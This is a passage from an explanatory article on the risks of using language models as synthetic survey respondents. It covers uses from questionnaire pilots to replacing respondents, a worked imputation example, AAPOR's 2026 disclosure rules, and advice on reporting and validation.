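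Correcting an average also doesn't make individual answers more accurate. Zhang and Ma tried a related method on personality scores, using some of the human answers to estimate the model's bias on each question. This almost eliminated the differences in average scores but had little effect on the correlation between the twins' answers to single questions and the real people's answers.

### Four uses with different risks

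The risk of using a model depends largely on whether a person will notice its mistakes. When a researcher uses synthetic respondents to test a questionnaire, she can check whether a problem they reveal is real. Rothschild and colleagues suggest using them to look for unproductive questions, confusing wording and unexpected combinations of answers. A false alarm wastes a few minutes. A missed problem is more serious, because a model may easily interpret a question that would confuse many people. Huang concludes in *LLMs Don't Respond Like Humans* that the differences between human and model answers hinder even the design and evaluation of questions, though training a model on human answers helps. A pilot with synthetic respondents should therefore come before one with people, not replace it.

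Using a model to generate hypotheses is also fairly safe if researchers later test them with people. A model might suggest five reasons people believe that cracking knuckles causes arthritis, and a survey could then find that only two of them are common. But the most common reason might not be among the five. A researcher can reduce this risk by interviewing a few believers before writing the survey.

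Filling gaps in human data is riskier because the model's answers go into the result. Suppose 800 out of 1,000 people answer a question and 40% of them get it right. The other 200 skip it, mostly because they don't know, and only 20% of them would have got it right. The true figure for all 1,000 is 36%. If a model fills in the missing answers and gets 90% of them right, the result is 50%. Ignoring the people who skipped the question would give 40%, which is closer to the true figure. Rothschild and colleagues recommend comparing a model's answers with those from conventional statistical methods, and warn against using a model for groups that are rare or absent in the human data.

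Replacing respondents entirely is the riskiest use, because the study may contain nothing that would reveal a mistake. Rothschild and colleagues point out that some people might accept more error for a lower price, especially for groups that are expensive to reach, but they suspect that models are less accurate for exactly those groups. A snack company would save little by simulating American students, who are cheap to survey. Simulating farmers in a remote region would save more, but the model's answers would probably be much less accurate.

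Businesses are nevertheless investing in using models to stand in for people. FiftyPlusOne's *Why 50+1 isn't collecting "synthetic polls"* (2026) notes that the survey company Qualtrics now lets clients combine synthetic and human panels, and that the company Simile raised $100 million to build systems that predict human behaviour. FiftyPlusOne, which combines polls to estimate public opinion, decided not to include synthetic ones.

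### What a study should report

The American Association for Public Opinion Research (AAPOR), a professional body for survey researchers, changed its rules in June 2026. AAPOR's *The Code of Professional Ethics and Practices* (2026) states that AI-generated responses are not research participants and that researchers should not use terms such as "poll" and "survey" for data created by AI. Researchers must disclose what the AI did, how they generated its answers, whether and how people checked its output, and how many human responses they collected.

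Other organisations have taken similar positions. NORC's *Human Data Remain Essential in the Age of Synthetic Respondents* argues that trustworthy research still needs high-quality human data. Pew does not use AI to simulate public opinion, according to *Pew Research warns AI-generated polling and fake respondents threaten survey accuracy* (2026). Both organisations conduct surveys of people, so they have a stake in the matter, but that is no reason to doubt that readers should know whether an answer came from a person.

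Rothschild and colleagues led the AAPOR task force that proposed the new disclosure rules. They also recommend disclosing more details in studies that others may want to reproduce, including the model's name and version, the dates of use, the prompts and any additional training. A study of errors should always report these details, because results can change from one version of a model to the next.

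The task force advises against reporting the number of AI respondents, which at first seems strange. But in the example above, "10,000 synthetic respondents" would suggest a very precise result, when the precision came almost entirely from 200 people. A clear report would give both estimates:

- 200 randomly selected adults answered the question, and 40% were correct, with a margin of error of about 7 points.
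- The corrected estimate was 42%, with a margin of error of between 7 and 8 points, depending on how closely the model's errors matched people's.

In such a report, researchers should also state how many models and prompts they tried and what share of the answers were "don't know". They should compare the language model's accuracy with a simple baseline, such as random answers or a statistical model trained on data from the same people.

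At least some test questions should be newer than the model's training text, so that the text can't contain the results. Lin recommends new questions for this reason, as well as varying the wording. Schröder and colleagues' study suggests a way to do both. For every question about a familiar myth, a researcher could add one that uses nearly the same words but has a different answer, then ask both people and the model the two questions. If people's answers change and the model's don't, its agreement with people on the original question is a poor reason to trust it on a new one.
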